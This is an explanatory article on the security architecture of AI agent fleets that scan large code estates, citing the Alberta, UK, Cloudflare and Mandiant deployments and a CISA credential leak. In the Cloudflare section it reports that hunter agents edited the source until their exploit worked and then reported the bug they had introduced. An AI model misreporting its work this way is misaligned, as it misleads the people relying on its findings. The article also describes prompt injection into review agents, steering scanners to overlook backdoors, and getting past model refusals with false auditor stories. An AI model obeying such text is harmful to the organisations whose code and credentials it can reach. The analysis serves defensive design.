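# Security architecture for fleets of AI agents that review large codebases

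## How fleets of AI agents scan a code estate

Software that searches other software for security flaws has existed for decades, and much of it works by comparing code with a list of known bad patterns. Governments and companies have recently started using AI agents for this work too. An agent here is a large language model that works in steps: it reads some code, chooses what to open next, calls tools such as a compiler, and writes down its conclusions. One agent can cover only a small part of a large program, so operators run dozens or hundreds at once. A fleet is a large group of agents that one system runs in parallel over an organisation's code. Teams keep that code in repositories, each of which stores the code of one program or service and a record of every change to it. The code estate is all the source code repositories the organisation owns, including their history and configuration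 files.

A fleet that scans code for security flaws also creates security risks. It can open more of an organisation's code than almost any employee can, and it produces a list of ways to break in. Some of the text it reads may also come from people outside the organisation. The seriousness of each risk depends on what the agents access as they work, which several operators described in some detail during 2026.

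The Canadian province of Alberta used about 50 AI agents to scan its entire code estate in 20 hours, according to *Government of Alberta uses Claude to find and fix cybersecurity vulnerabilities*, a case study that the AI company Anthropic published on 6 July 2026. The estate holds 3,400 repositories and 466 million lines of code, which support roughly 1,280 applications for 27 ministries. Most of that code had never had a systematic security review. The agents worked in parallel using Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models work on software. A rules engine first scanned each repository for known patterns. The model then reviewed what the rules had flagged and cited the exact file and line so that developers could check. Ministry engineers approved every patch before it shipped.

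Those totals average about 137,000 lines per repository. Fifty agents working for 20 hours make 1,000 agent-hours, so each agent averaged about 466,000 lines an hour, or roughly 130 a second.

The model itself probably read only a small part of the code. This is an inference from the pace and the two-stage design, but the Government of Alberta's announcement, *Alberta sets North American standard for AI*, says the agents reviewed all 466 million lines. Models read text in tokens, which are fragments of a few characters each. *The Augmented Auditor* (Tellier and Vincent, 2026) estimates that a million tokens hold about 3.5 megabytes of raw code. If lines average 35 characters, reading Alberta's estate once would take about 4.7 billion tokens. Each agent would have had to read a million tokens every 13 minutes for 20 hours, with no time allowed for analysis. Cloudflare, whose network sits in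 front of millions of websites, runs agents that read code closely and also execute it. Its *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reports that they take three to four hours on a repository of about 30,000 lines. At that rate, one such system would need around 54,000 hours for an estate of Alberta's size.

So the rules engine most likely scanned the 466 million lines, and Claude read the flagged passages with some of the code around them. Tellier and Vincent, who test clients' systems for the security firm Synacktiv, build their own tool on the same principle to save money. CodeQL, a program that turns code into a searchable database, picks out candidate paths, and the model reads only those. However, Anthropic says the Alberta scan found issues that traditional scanners had missed. Claude may have also read code that the rules hadn't flagged, though a better set of rules would explain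 it too. Neither Anthropic nor the province gives the number of flaws found or the share of false alarms, and both have an interest in the result looking good.

The system needed permission to open all 3,400 repositories, whatever share of the code the model read. That share determines how much code goes to the model provider (the company or internal service that runs the model) and how much text of uncertain origin reaches a model.

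### Other deployments

The UK began with public repositories. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3) ran weekly hackathons in which teams from nine government organisations scanned them with the most capable models available (UK Government, *When AI Leaves the Lab*). *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on 15 June that the teams recorded 407 findings in a month and spent £13,000 on model tokens, about £32 a finding. A finding is a record of a suspected or confirmed vulnerability, with its location and evidence. The £32 excludes salaries, and the 407 findings include weaknesses that departments already understood and had mitigated, so it is not the cost of finding a new, exploitable flaw.

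GC3 started with public code because it had already passed scrutiny before publication, so departments could send it to outside model providers with little further review. A leak during the hackathons would have exposed the findings but not the code. GC3 plans to extend the second phase to closed-source estates, which lack this advantage.

The teams built their own tooling, and their designs differed. One ran each repository through a chain of six agents (triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge, summary), each challenging the one before, and a team member then checked every line by hand. Another ran traditional scanners first and gave models the ranked output as leads, much as Alberta did. A department with hundreds of services wrote its audit method into five reusable sets of instructions, so that any operator could apply it the same way to any repository. GC3 concluded that the structure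 around the models mattered more than which model a team used.

Evidence about the US government is thinner. Reuters' *Exclusive-US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*, published on 6 July 2026, relies on three unnamed sources. They said the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal networks, was scanning government repositories with Mythos, an Anthropic model with a reputation for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Two said the audits had already found many flaws. Reuters could not establish how much code the agency had covered or how severe the flaws were, and neither Anthropic nor CISA confirmed the story.

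A CISA official has since commented on the record, but his remarks fall short of confirmation because he named neither Mythos nor any federal repository. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, Jay Gazlay, the agency's acting head of vulnerability management, told a conference on 28 October that his team had used a frontier model to turn a relatively minor flaw in widely used software into one that let an attacker run code remotely. He also said that most vulnerabilities do not need a patch, and that he wants to see proof before telling anyone to act. In practice, proof usually means a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates a vulnerability by triggering it.

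Since then, organisations have become able to buy agent scans from the site that hosts their code. In early November, LeMagIT's *Chasse aux vulnérabilités* (2026) reported that GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, was adding agent scans to its paid security modules to complement CodeQL rather than replace it. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026), from 3 December, explains that any developer with write access to a repository can start a scan, which picks files and functions to examine within a time limit. A deeper version for audits and major releases, built on Microsoft's MDASH system, is in private preview.

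*Using AI agents to secure Google infrastructure* (Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan, 2026) describes agents that continuously scan Google's code. They check every change to the hundreds of millions of lines the company deploys on its infrastructure, and the paper reports that this stops hundreds of vulnerabilities a month. Alberta has also moved toward continuous scanning since its big sweep. Anthropic reports that the province has specialised agents that check each application against roughly 95 security controls on every pass. Continuous review needs standing access, so an operator can't withdraw the fleet's access as it could after a one-day sweep.

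### Access tokens, build pipelines and prompt injection

One flaw from the UK hackathons shows how a stranger's text can endanger the systems around a repository. Code usually reaches its users through a build pipeline, a series of automatic steps that test it, package it and install it on servers. To run unattended, the pipeline holds access tokens, which are unrelated to the tokens in which models read text. An access token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a username and password. Anyone who copies it can do whatever it permits until it expires or someone cancels it.

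The flawed repository supported a key government digital service and ran its pipeline on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. The UK Government explains that an outsider could start the pipeline by posting a specially structured comment on an open pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. GitHub's usual protections against unknown contributors did not apply, because they cover pipelines triggered by a pull request, not by a comment. The pipeline would then copy part of the comment into its deployment settings, and a later step would execute it as a command on the build machine. That command could extract the access tokens and use them to manipulate pull requests or give an outsider the status of a trusted contributor. GC3 found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

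Prompt injection does the same thing to a language model, using text in the material an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. TecnoAndroid's *GitHub, nuovo scanner per agenti AI contro la prompt injection* describes the indirect form, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, document or comment, and an agent that reads them takes unforeseen actions. An engineer could repair the pipeline flaw by changing specific steps in one workflow, but a model receives its instructions and the code under review as one stream of text, so there is no equivalent step to repair. Any code comment or documentation file that a fleet reads could carry an injection.

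### One repository through Cloudflare's harness

A model's context window limits how much text it can hold at once. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which describes tests of an early version of Mythos on more than fifty of the company's own repositories, reports that a single agent session on a 100,000-line repository usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of the surface before the window fills. The software then compresses the session to make room, and earlier findings can be lost.

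Cloudflare's remedy is a harness, the ordinary software around the models that hands out tasks, supplies tools, stores results and checks output. The harness splits the search into narrow tasks and gives each to a worker, which is one running agent with its task, tools and temporary workspace. By June, Cloudflare had covered 128 repositories this way, using pools of 50 to 200 workers. It keeps each agent's context window less than a quarter full. Every stage writes to a single database outside the models, which serves as the agents' memory, so a crash loses only the task in progress.

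GitHub's security researchers also split the work into narrow tasks. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026), Peter Stöckli of GitHub says that the right place to split the work depends on the model, and that with current models, too many instructions can now close off useful lines of search.

Suppose the harness starts on a service of about 30,000 lines, the size Cloudflare uses for its benchmark. In the first stage, recon, an agent reads the repository from the top down and sends subagents into each subsystem. Together they write an architecture document that covers the build commands, the places where outside input enters, and the trust boundaries, where data passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. Every later agent takes this document as shared context. The recon agents also write the first queue of tasks. As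 far as Cloudflare describes it, recon involves only reading and writing. In the June version, the recon agents can also invent attack classes specific to the repository, in addition to the ten or so built-in ones.

Hunting comes next and uses almost all of the computing budget. Each hunter gets one class of attack and a hint about where to look, such as command injection in a particular function. Cloudflare typically has about fifty hunters working at once. A hunter reads the relevant code and the architecture document. It also compiles fragments of the program, builds small versions of it and attacks them inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what running code can read, change or contact. Cloudflare credits the sandbox with the largest single improvement in the quality of its results. Testing this way means that the fleet's own machines run code from the repository alongside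 attack code that a model has just written.

Besides reporting findings, a hunter can create a sibling agent to pursue something interesting outside its own task. These siblings account for about 9% of tasks across the fleet. A hunter can also write to a wishlist when it lacks something it needs, such as a virtual machine, a build environment or configuration files from the live production systems. A person supplies the item and the harness runs the task again. The wishlist is the most popular tool in the system, and agents had written to it 25,472 times by June. It also gives agents a standing way to ask people for more access.

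Cloudflare gave its hunters access to Semgrep, a conventional rules-based scanner, but they did not call it once in a month. This does not necessarily count against the rules-first design of Alberta and of the British team, because they have far less time per line of code. An organisation that can spend hours on 30,000 lines can let models read freely, but one that has a day to scan 466 million lines has to filter first.

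Before a hunter agent may file a finding, it must state who the attacker is and what boundary the attack crosses. It must also attach a proposed patch and a proof of concept written as a test. The test must run against the original code, because Cloudflare found that agents would edit the source until their exploit worked and then report the bug they had introduced.

Validation has two passes. First, plain code checks that the files cited in the finding exist and that the patch and test parse. Then an independent agent with a different prompt rereads the source and tries to disprove the finding. It can run the proof of concept, and validators often use the wishlist when they lack the environment to do so. The harness lets the agent write only a verdict, so it cannot add vulnerabilities to the list, but it can remove real ones by wrongly rejecting them. As the recon stage improved, the share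 of candidates that failed the first validation dropped from 40% to 11%.

The gapfill agent then looks for gaps in coverage and writes new hunting tasks to fill them. It uses the hunters' notes on areas they touched but did not examine properly, and a grid in which the harness tracks coverage by code area and attack class. Meanwhile, deduplication merges findings that share a root cause. Cloudflare found that this step needed dedicated agents, because deciding whether two descriptions of a subtle logic error concern the same bug takes a fair amount of reasoning.

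The tracing stage extends the scan to other repositories. When a confirmed flaw is in a library that other Cloudflare services use, the harness starts one tracer for each repository that depends on the library. Each tracer uses an index of function and variable names across all the repositories to work out whether an attacker's input could reach the flaw from outside. Cloudflare calls this the most important stage because it separates flaws from vulnerabilities that someone can actually reach. A worker confined to one repository could not perform it. Each tracer writes its conclusion, and if an attacker's input can reach the flaw, this leads to new hunting tasks for the other repositories.

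In Cloudflare's May account, feedback meant turning reachable traces into hunting tasks in the affected repositories. By the June account, that was part of tracing, and the feedback agent had a broader job. It reads validation failures, shallow runs and repeated misses, and rewrites the prompts of tasks still in the queue. Its output becomes other agents' instructions, so if it has absorbed an injected instruction, it can pass it on directly.

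In May, an agent at Cloudflare's report stage wrote the report in a fixed format, corrected its own formatting errors and submitted the result through an API. In June, Cloudflare listed the stage as "just a script, no model required", which leaves one fewer point where hostile text can steer a model.

For the 30,000-line service, this process yields about 100 findings. They go into a findings store, the database that holds a fleet's findings, exploits and proposed patches. Cloudflare's contained 13,841 findings in June. A second set of agents, running on a different model, then takes about three more hours to reduce the 100 findings to 80 distinct bugs. One of these agents judges whether each bug matters in production. Code alone isn't enough to judge this, so the agent also searches the company wiki, the ticket system, configuration data and any other sources it can reach. It reads more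 widely than any other agent Cloudflare describes, and ordinary employees can write freely to many of its sources. Another agent drafts the fix, which a person must review.

### Mandiant's harness, in which people run the exploits

Google Cloud's *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (2026) describes the Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness (AVDH), which consultants at Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, use on clients' code. An explorer agent first identifies the kind of program, reads the documentation and marks directories to skip. It then sends specialist agents into areas such as authentication and routing, and another agent merges their notes into a threat model, an account of who might attack the program and where they could get in. The pipeline stops until a consultant approves the threat model. Cloudflare describes no such check on its recon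 stage, although that stage's output guides the later stages in much the same way.

Once the consultant agrees, discovery agents on a small, cheap model read every file in scope and extract the points where user input enters. For each entry point, an enrichment agent gathers the permission checks and input filters that apply to it, which may be many files away in a large application. Two kinds of agent then propose flaws. One looks for missing or misdirected access checks, and the other follows user input through the program to see whether it reaches somewhere dangerous, such as a database query. These agents do little checking of their own proposals at this stage, and a confidence filter set by the consultant limits how many go forward. Several validation agents then assess each proposal, with settings adjusted to vary their reasoning, and a final agent weighs their verdicts and marks the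 proposal as confirmed, disproven or outside the threat model.

The agents do not execute the client's code at any stage in this description. Consultants do that afterwards, when they reproduce each confirmed finding, run the proof of concept themselves and discard whatever fails. Besides code, Mandiant feeds inventories of the client's systems, lists of software components, architecture documents and threat intelligence into the harness for the agents to read.

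Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* reports Mandiant's results, which nobody outside the company appears to have checked. AVDH scanned tens of millions of lines of code in ten months, and in one investigation it found more than 100 verified, serious flaws in two days. Intruders had already stolen that client's repositories, and the defenders were trying to find the weaknesses before the intruders did.

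Leaving execution to humans takes consultants' time, and Cloudflare's 50 to 200 workers would soon overwhelm any team that tried to reproduce every exploit manually. But as Google describes Mandiant's design, an attacker who uses the code an agent reads to steer it doesn't gain a machine to run commands on. The attacker would still have influence over an agent that can read the client's code and the map of its systems.

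## What read access to every repository amounts to

Permission to read code is one of the weakest permissions a code-hosting platform grants, and a fleet that only looks for flaws seems to need little else. The fleet's effective privilege is everything it can reach by using what it reads, including any passwords and keys it finds, so it can exceed the nominal privilege listed in the fleet's permissions.

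The fleet's effective privilege covers the repositories it may open and every system that working credentials in those repositories unlock. Some of those systems hold credentials to further systems, which also count, and so on until no new systems turn up. Firewalls shrink this set, because many credentials only work from inside the organisation's network. The remaining set is the most that someone in control of the fleet could reach. It doesn't predict what the agents will do, since an agent that reads a password has no particular reason to log in with it.

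A natural argument for approving a fleet is that it only reads, so it is low-risk. This is right about one thing: a read-only token can't insert a backdoor into the code. But for the conclusion to follow, four other things need to be true:

- The code contains no working credentials.
- Without credentials, code and configuration files are of little use to an intruder.
- A large collection of files is no more sensitive than the most sensitive file in it.
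- The fleet's access stays as it was when someone approved it.

### Working credentials in private code

Developers are supposed to keep passwords and keys in a protected store that programs read from when they run, but they often write them directly into files. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports at least one of these hardcoded secrets in 32.2% of internal repositories, against 5.6% of public ones. GitGuardian sells tools for finding such secrets, and the report does not specify whose internal repositories it counted. Many of the secrets may also have expired, so the share of repositories that would give an intruder access to another system may be lower than 32.2%.

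Another part of the research comes closer to that number. GitGuardian searched code servers and image registries that thousands of organisations had left open to the internet without a login. On the servers that ran GitLab, a popular code-hosting program, 12% of repositories contained secrets, and 12% of the 57,000 secrets worked. If each of those repositories had held exactly one secret, about 1.4% of the repositories on these servers would have held a working one. The true share could be higher or lower, depending on how the secrets were distributed.

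The estimate may be too low because GitGuardian could test a secret only where it had a way to query the service behind it. About 37,000 of the 57,000 secrets were generic, such as passwords with no recognisable format, and some of those probably worked too. The estimate may also be too high for a typical organisation, since one that leaves its code server open to the internet is probably worse than average at managing secrets. An assumption of 2% seems reasonable for a rough calculation, but it is not a measured rate.

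Read access also exposes old secrets, because a deleted file stays readable in the repository's history and deleting it does not cancel the key. In *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported*, Dylan Ayrey says his company tracked 10,000 secrets leaked in public repositories and found 74% still valid a month later. In more than half of the cases where developers removed the file, they never replaced the key. Ayrey created TruffleHog, a tool that searches code for secrets, so he also has a commercial interest in the problem. GitGuardian retested public secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and 64% still worked in January 2026.

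### The chance of meeting a working credential

If each repository independently has a 2% chance of holding a live credential, the chance that none of *n* repositories holds one is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Repositories read | Chance of at least one live credential | Expected number of repositories with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 68 | 75% | 1.4 |
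| 126 (average for one Alberta ministry) | 92% | 2.5 |
| 3,400 (Alberta's whole estate) | almost 100% | 68 |

Live credentials aren't spread independently across real repositories. A careless team will probably leave keys in several of its projects and a careful team in none, so the middle rows could be well off for any particular group. This doesn't affect the expected 68 in the last row. Even if only one repository in a thousand held a live credential, instead of 2%, a fleet reading the whole estate of 3,400 would have a 97% chance of finding at least one, and would find 3.4 on average.

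The calculation ignores what each credential opens, and some will belong to test systems that hold nothing of value. GitGuardian's risk models classify about 10% of working secrets as low-impact. If each of the 68 repositories holds one secret, that still leaves around 60 with a secret of more than low impact.

An organisation can search for secrets and revoke them before it gives agents access. This is worth doing, but an automatic search misses some. GitGuardian says that 46% of the secrets it rates as critical belong to types that no automatic check can confirm as working, so teams that fix only confirmed secrets leave the unconfirmed ones in place.

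### The Private-CISA leak

In May 2026, researchers found a public GitHub repository named Private-CISA that was full of credentials belonging to CISA, a US agency. Reuters' sources later said the agency was scanning government code with Mythos. The leak did not involve AI agents, but it is a good test of the claim that reading is harmless, because outsiders have described in detail what someone with only read access to the repository could have done next.

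CISA's post-mortem, *Lessons from CISA's Recent Cyber Incident*, says someone copied one of the agency's build and deployment repositories to a personal GitHub account to create cloud infrastructure, and also uploaded administrator and build credentials. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), journalist Brian Krebs's security news site, traced the account to an employee of Nightwing, a government contractor. Philippe Caturegli, founder of the security consultancy Seralys, told the site he suspected the person was using GitHub to move files between a work laptop and a home computer.

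GitHub's push protection guards against this kind of mistake by checking code while a developer uploads it and blocking the upload if it detects a secret (GitHub, *Secret leakage risks*). The repository's logs showed that the contractor had switched push protection off.

The repository had been public since 13 November 2025, but Ayrey told KrebsOnSecurity that some of the most sensitive secrets were added in late April 2026. GitGuardian's *How We Got a CISA GitHub Leak Taken Down in 26 Hours* (2026) says that the company's automatic system had sent nine warnings by 13 May. KrebsOnSecurity later reported that CISA had ignored them, but GitGuardian says the emails went to the person who uploaded the files, so the agency may never have seen them.

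GitGuardian's researchers at first thought the repository was a hoax, partly because of file names such as "Important AWS Tokens.txt". It held 844 MB of data, about 40% of it version history. They reported it on 14 May and received only an automatic acknowledgement. The next day they contacted Krebs and reached CISA directly, and the repository went offline that evening.

Caturegli found that some of the credentials gave highly privileged access to three accounts on GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for the US government. They remained valid for 48 hours after the repository disappeared. On 20 May, Ayrey tested a more powerful credential, which also worked.

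The private key belonged to a GitHub App called arc-runners-dso. A GitHub App is a program with its own identity on GitHub, which it proves with its key. CISA had installed this one on a GitHub organisation, a group of repositories under common management, with access to every repository in the group. According to Ayrey, the App could read all the source code and the logs of automated workflows. It could also change repository settings and manage runners, the machines that execute build pipelines.

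The App therefore had the same nominal access to source code as a scanning fleet, since it could read everything but change nothing. Its administrative permissions made that limit almost meaningless. Ayrey explains that an attacker could have registered their own machine as a runner. Workflows that used the organisation's own runners would then have run on the attacker's machine, with access to the repositories' secrets and the credentials for installing software on servers. The attacker could also have weakened branch protection, the rules that control how changes enter the main version of the code. The same permission covered deploy keys, which are credentials for a single repository. GitHub lets an administrator give a deploy key write access, so the attacker could probably have used one to change code, which the App could not do.

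So one directory in one repository gave access to every repository in the organisation, and from there to the credentials in its pipelines. Private-CISA held other keys of this sort, including three master keys for Artifactory, the agency's store of software packages. Ayrey says a master key encrypts all the secrets kept in the store.

Ayrey reported the App key to Krebs, who told CISA, and the key had stopped working by 21 May. A day later, KrebsOnSecurity reported that the agency was still replacing many of the other credentials. Ayrey counts more than ten replacement procedures across at least six vendors. CISA concedes the work took longer than it expected, and blames the complexity of its systems and their connections with federal and industry partners. It eventually replaced every credential in every environment where the contractor had been an administrator.

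CISA also says its logs show no use of the leaked credentials outside its own environments, and no exposure of customer or mission data. The first claim, taken literally, is hard to reconcile with the accounts of Caturegli and Ayrey, who both say they tested leaked credentials and found that they worked. CISA may mean that it found no malicious use. Ayrey thinks criminals or foreign governments probably noticed the repository too, because attackers watch the same public feed of GitHub activity that his company does, but he hasn't shown that anyone did.

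It is unclear whether a fleet reading only CISA's official repositories would have found the App key. CISA admits that its private repositories contained secrets, but doesn't say which ones, and the contractor may have added the key from somewhere else. Guillaume Valadon, one of the GitGuardian researchers, thinks thorough internal scanning could have caught the plain-text passwords and the backups long before they left the agency. That is an argument for a fleet, because an agent that can read a forgotten key can also report it. But the report then contains the key or its location, and the key still works until someone revokes it.

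### What remains after the keys are gone

Even if an organisation cancelled every credential in its code, anyone who could read the code would still learn how its systems fit together. Teams increasingly describe their servers and networks in configuration files, which a program uses to build them automatically. Private-CISA included 14 Amazon account numbers, covering everything from development to production, as well as network address ranges, firewall rules and the definitions of several build pipelines. Ayrey points out that these details remain valid after the keys expire. An agency can replace a password in minutes once it knows where the password is used, but rearranging a network takes far longer.

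Configuration files also show which systems trust each other. For example, a build file names the package store that the build draws from, and every program built that way trusts whatever the store supplies. Caturegli described CISA's package store as a prime target because an intruder who put a backdoor in one package could get it installed with each new build.

Such a map matters less when the defences behind it are strong. A well-designed system should withstand an attacker who knows its layout, and CISA says that checking access at every step, including in its development systems, helped it respond to the leak. The map gives no access by itself, but an intruder who is already inside can use it to skip much of the exploration that defenders hope to notice.

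Reading files together reveals more than reading them separately. The file that held the App's key did not indicate what the key opened, and standard scanners would have labelled it a generic private key, like many others in the repository. To log in, Ayrey also needed the number that identified the App, which was in a separate file and gives no access by itself. A model that reads the whole directory could probably connect the two, while a program that examines each file separately would not.

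The database passwords are a clearer case. All six combined the environment's name with the service's name, so anyone who saw the development passwords could guess the production ones. Cancelling only the passwords that appeared in the repository would have left the guessable ones in use. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the contractor had elsewhere used passwords made of a platform's name and the current year.

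The same thing can happen between repositories. One team's code might show that an internal payroll service accepts any request from a certain part of the network without a password. Another team might run a public tool in that part of the network that fetches any web address a user types in. Each team could reasonably call its own repository low-risk, since neither shows a way in. Someone who reads both can reach the payroll service from the internet through the tool.

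An estate of 3,400 repositories contains about 5.8 million pairs, so no committee could review the combinations by hand. Cloudflare's tracers look for paths of this kind. The evidence that aggregation makes harmless data sensitive consists mostly of this sort of reasoning and individual incidents. The effect is much harder to measure than the number of leaked keys, because someone would have to decide in advance which combinations count as sensitive.

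The largest incident of this kind in GitGuardian's report involved only copying, at least at first. In October 2025, a criminal group called Crimson Collective took 570 GB of data from 28,000 repositories on a server used by the consulting arm of Red Hat, a software company. The data included credentials, network configurations and descriptions of infrastructure, and the theft affected about 800 client organisations. The group claimed that it used the credentials to enter clients' systems, but criminals have reasons to exaggerate.

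### Access that grows as the fleet works

A fleet reads more than the repositories. The Cloudflare agent that judges whether a bug matters in production also reads the wiki, tickets and configuration data. It reaches them through connectors that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to query other systems.

This improves the agent's verdicts but also exposes it to more secrets. GitGuardian found that 28% of the incidents it recorded in 2025 arose entirely outside code, in chat, tickets, wikis and similar tools. The same secret appeared in both code and those tools in only 4% of incidents. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of the incidents outside code as critical, against 43.7% of those found only in code, perhaps because people paste keys into a chat when something important has broken. These are a vendor's ratings of its own alerts, but the small overlap suggests that an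 agent with access to code and tickets would see many credentials that a code-only agent would not, all of which the estimate of 68 excludes.

The connectors need credentials too. In 2025, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, and 2,117 of them worked. An organisation that builds its own agents may well have similar files in its private repositories, where its review agents will read them.

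Cloudflare's wishlist increases the fleet's access one request at a time. Each request may be sensible, but the person who provides a production configuration file to confirm one bug is probably thinking about that bug, not about everything else the fleet can already read. Some changes may not need a person. Cloudflare says a separate coding system can monitor the logs and rebuild an agent's container with whatever was missing. Rebuilding the container changes the agent's tools, though not necessarily its permissions, so the running setup gradually diverges from the approved one.

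The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, treats this as a central risk. In one of its scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access and checks its permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on it. An attacker who compromises a minor tool then inherits all of the purchasing agent's privileges and approves payments. The scenario is invented, but a code review fleet would have the same weakness if its operator checked the fleet's read access only at the start.

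The guidance also tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It is hard to see how a scan of all a government's code could comply. CISA co-wrote the guidance and, if Reuters' sources are right, was scanning government repositories within months. The guidance may not have been written with defensive scanning in mind, where leaving the code unread is also a risk. An operator that goes ahead should at least recognise that it is making an exception to the guidance.

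### Developers, backup systems and conventional scanners

Organisations already give people and programs wide access, so a fleet is less novel than it may seem. For example, CISA's runner App was ordinary automation, and it could read every repository in its group.

A developer can usually change the few repositories they work on, while a scanning fleet can read every repository but needs no write access. If a developer regularly uses ten repositories, the 2% assumption gives an 18% chance that at least one holds a live credential. Their computer holds other credentials too. GitGuardian analysed data from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack in which malicious software packages collected secrets from the machines that installed them. Of the 6,943 machines covered, 44% held more than ten secrets, but 59% were automated build runners, so this is not a measurement of developers' laptops. Some individuals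 also have far more access than their colleagues. The contractor in the CISA leak administered the agency's code development platform and could probably reach as much as a fleet would.

A backup system may copy every repository, with its history, and is as sensitive as a fleet of agents in that anyone who steals an unencrypted copy gets everything in it. But the backup program copies files without interpreting them, so it doesn't identify what a key opens, and instructions hidden in code comments don't affect it. The organisation can also encrypt the copies so that the company storing them can't read them, whereas a model has to receive readable text. A thief could still run their own agents over a stolen backup, which would remove much of this advantage.

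Conventional code scanners are the closest comparison, since they also produce a list of flaws and may have the same nominal privilege as the fleet, with a token for every repository. In that case, a thief who stole the scanner's token would get the same code as one who stole the fleet's, so organisations that haven't considered this risk for their scanners probably should.

A rules-based scanner applies the same patterns regardless of what a file's comments contain. A cleverly written file might hide a flaw from the scanner or crash it, but it won't make the scanner open the company wiki or ask an engineer for a production file. A fleet's agents, by contrast, choose their next step based on what they have just read, and some of them can run programs. Someone without an agent's legitimate authority can therefore use hostile text to induce the agent to misuse it. A program misled in this way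 is called a confused deputy.

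## What an attacker gains from the fleet

An attacker who takes control of a fleet, or steals from it, may want the source code, the credentials, the list of unfixed flaws, the ability to make the scanner overlook something, influence over patches, or free use of a capable model. Criminals, spies and dishonest insiders would rank these differently, so it matters which of them an organisation expects to face.

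### The six prizes

Extortion groups want source code so they can threaten to publish it, and foreign intelligence services want it so they can look for ways into the systems that run it. A thief can study a stolen copy on their own machines for as long as they like, and the owner's monitoring won't detect this.

Credentials suit criminals who want money quickly, because they can use a working key without further research. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how a criminal group called TeamPCP took cloud keys and GitHub tokens from build systems, then profited from them through partnerships with ransomware and extortion gangs. Defenders may have only hours to respond, whereas CISA took days to cancel some of its leaked keys. *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a case from the second quarter of 2026 in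 which attackers who had broken into a cloud system took less than six hours to plan, build and run an AI-driven campaign to collect credentials.

The list of unfixed flaws would help anyone planning a break-in, especially an attacker targeting one particular organisation, such as an intelligence service interested in a ministry. Many findings include a working proof of concept. Attackers now use AI to do this kind of work themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Markovic reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) that Google and Mandiant have since found a framework that exploits patched flaws without human input. Owners can protect themselves from those flaws by installing the patches, but many of the flaws in a findings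 store have no patch yet.

Findings also tend to build up in the store faster than people can fix them. Cloudflare's *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026) points out that AI has sped up the search for flaws far more than the work of writing, testing and shipping fixes. If findings arrive at a steady rate, the number open at any time equals the number arriving each month multiplied by the average number of months needed to fix one. At the British hackathons' rate of 407 a month, and with an average fix time of two months, a thief could expect to get about 800 open findings, though not all would be exploitable.

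Attackers benefit if they can make the scanner overlook something, such as a backdoor a contractor has planted or a flaw an intruder is already using. They benefit more as the organisation comes to trust the fleet, because staff are less likely to recheck code it has cleared. A miss caused by an attacker is also hard to tell from an ordinary one. Google Cloud measures what AVDH misses by running it on programs with planted flaws. This would reveal a general decline in the harness's performance, but not the suppression of one finding in a client's code.

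An attacker who can influence patches could gain lasting access to many systems, because everyone who installs the patched program also installs the attacker's change. The patch would still have to get past a human reviewer. Cloudflare found that some patches from an AI coding assistant fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else the code depended on, so a reviewer who noticed a harmful change might take it for an ordinary mistake and not raise an alarm.

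Free use of a model attracts people who resell access, and attackers who don't want an account in their own name. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes tools that register model accounts in bulk and pool them to avoid limits and bans. Free use is probably worth the least money of anything an attacker could gain, since even the British hackathons spent little on model tokens. Attackers also often tell a model a false story to get past its refusals, for example that they are security auditors. On a fleet's account, their requests would blend in with the fleet's constant, legitimate requests for vulnerabilities and exploits. Google also warns that intruders could use an organisation's own models and tools to search for sensitive information, although it doesn't report having seen this. A fleet would suit this search well because it already has permission to open so much.

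### Why stolen source code is worth more now

Source code has always helped intruders, but someone had to read it. A search by Mandiant suggests that agents can now do much of that reading. Mandiant spent two days searching a client's stolen repositories with AVDH, an agent harness, and found at least 100 flaws that Google Cloud rates as critical. Google Cloud says a manual review would have taken far longer. The intruders had the same code and could have run the same kind of search.

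Google doesn't say how large the repositories were or how many of the flaws an outsider could have reached, so the figure of 100 doesn't mean 100 ways to break in. In a more direct example from Google, Mandiant ran the source code of a web application through AVDH during a simulated attack on a client. It quickly found a flaw that let the testers run code remotely, which gave them their first foothold.

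Attackers can build a similar fleet. Cloudflare has published the design of its harness, which it runs with whichever frontier model best suits the task. Help Net Security's *OpenHack* (2026) describes a free set of agents and tools from the Dutch security firm Hadrian that runs inside coding programs such as Claude Code. The set has 12 families of expert agents and a separate agent that decides which verified flaws become final findings. Hadrian's chief executive says OpenHack shows that security teams don't need Mythos to find critical vulnerabilities. Lair's *From AI Agents to RCE* (2026) describes a harness that the security firm Quarkslab built for itself. The harness found several flaws in FreeRDP, a free remote-desktop program, that an attacker could chain together to run code on someone else's machine.

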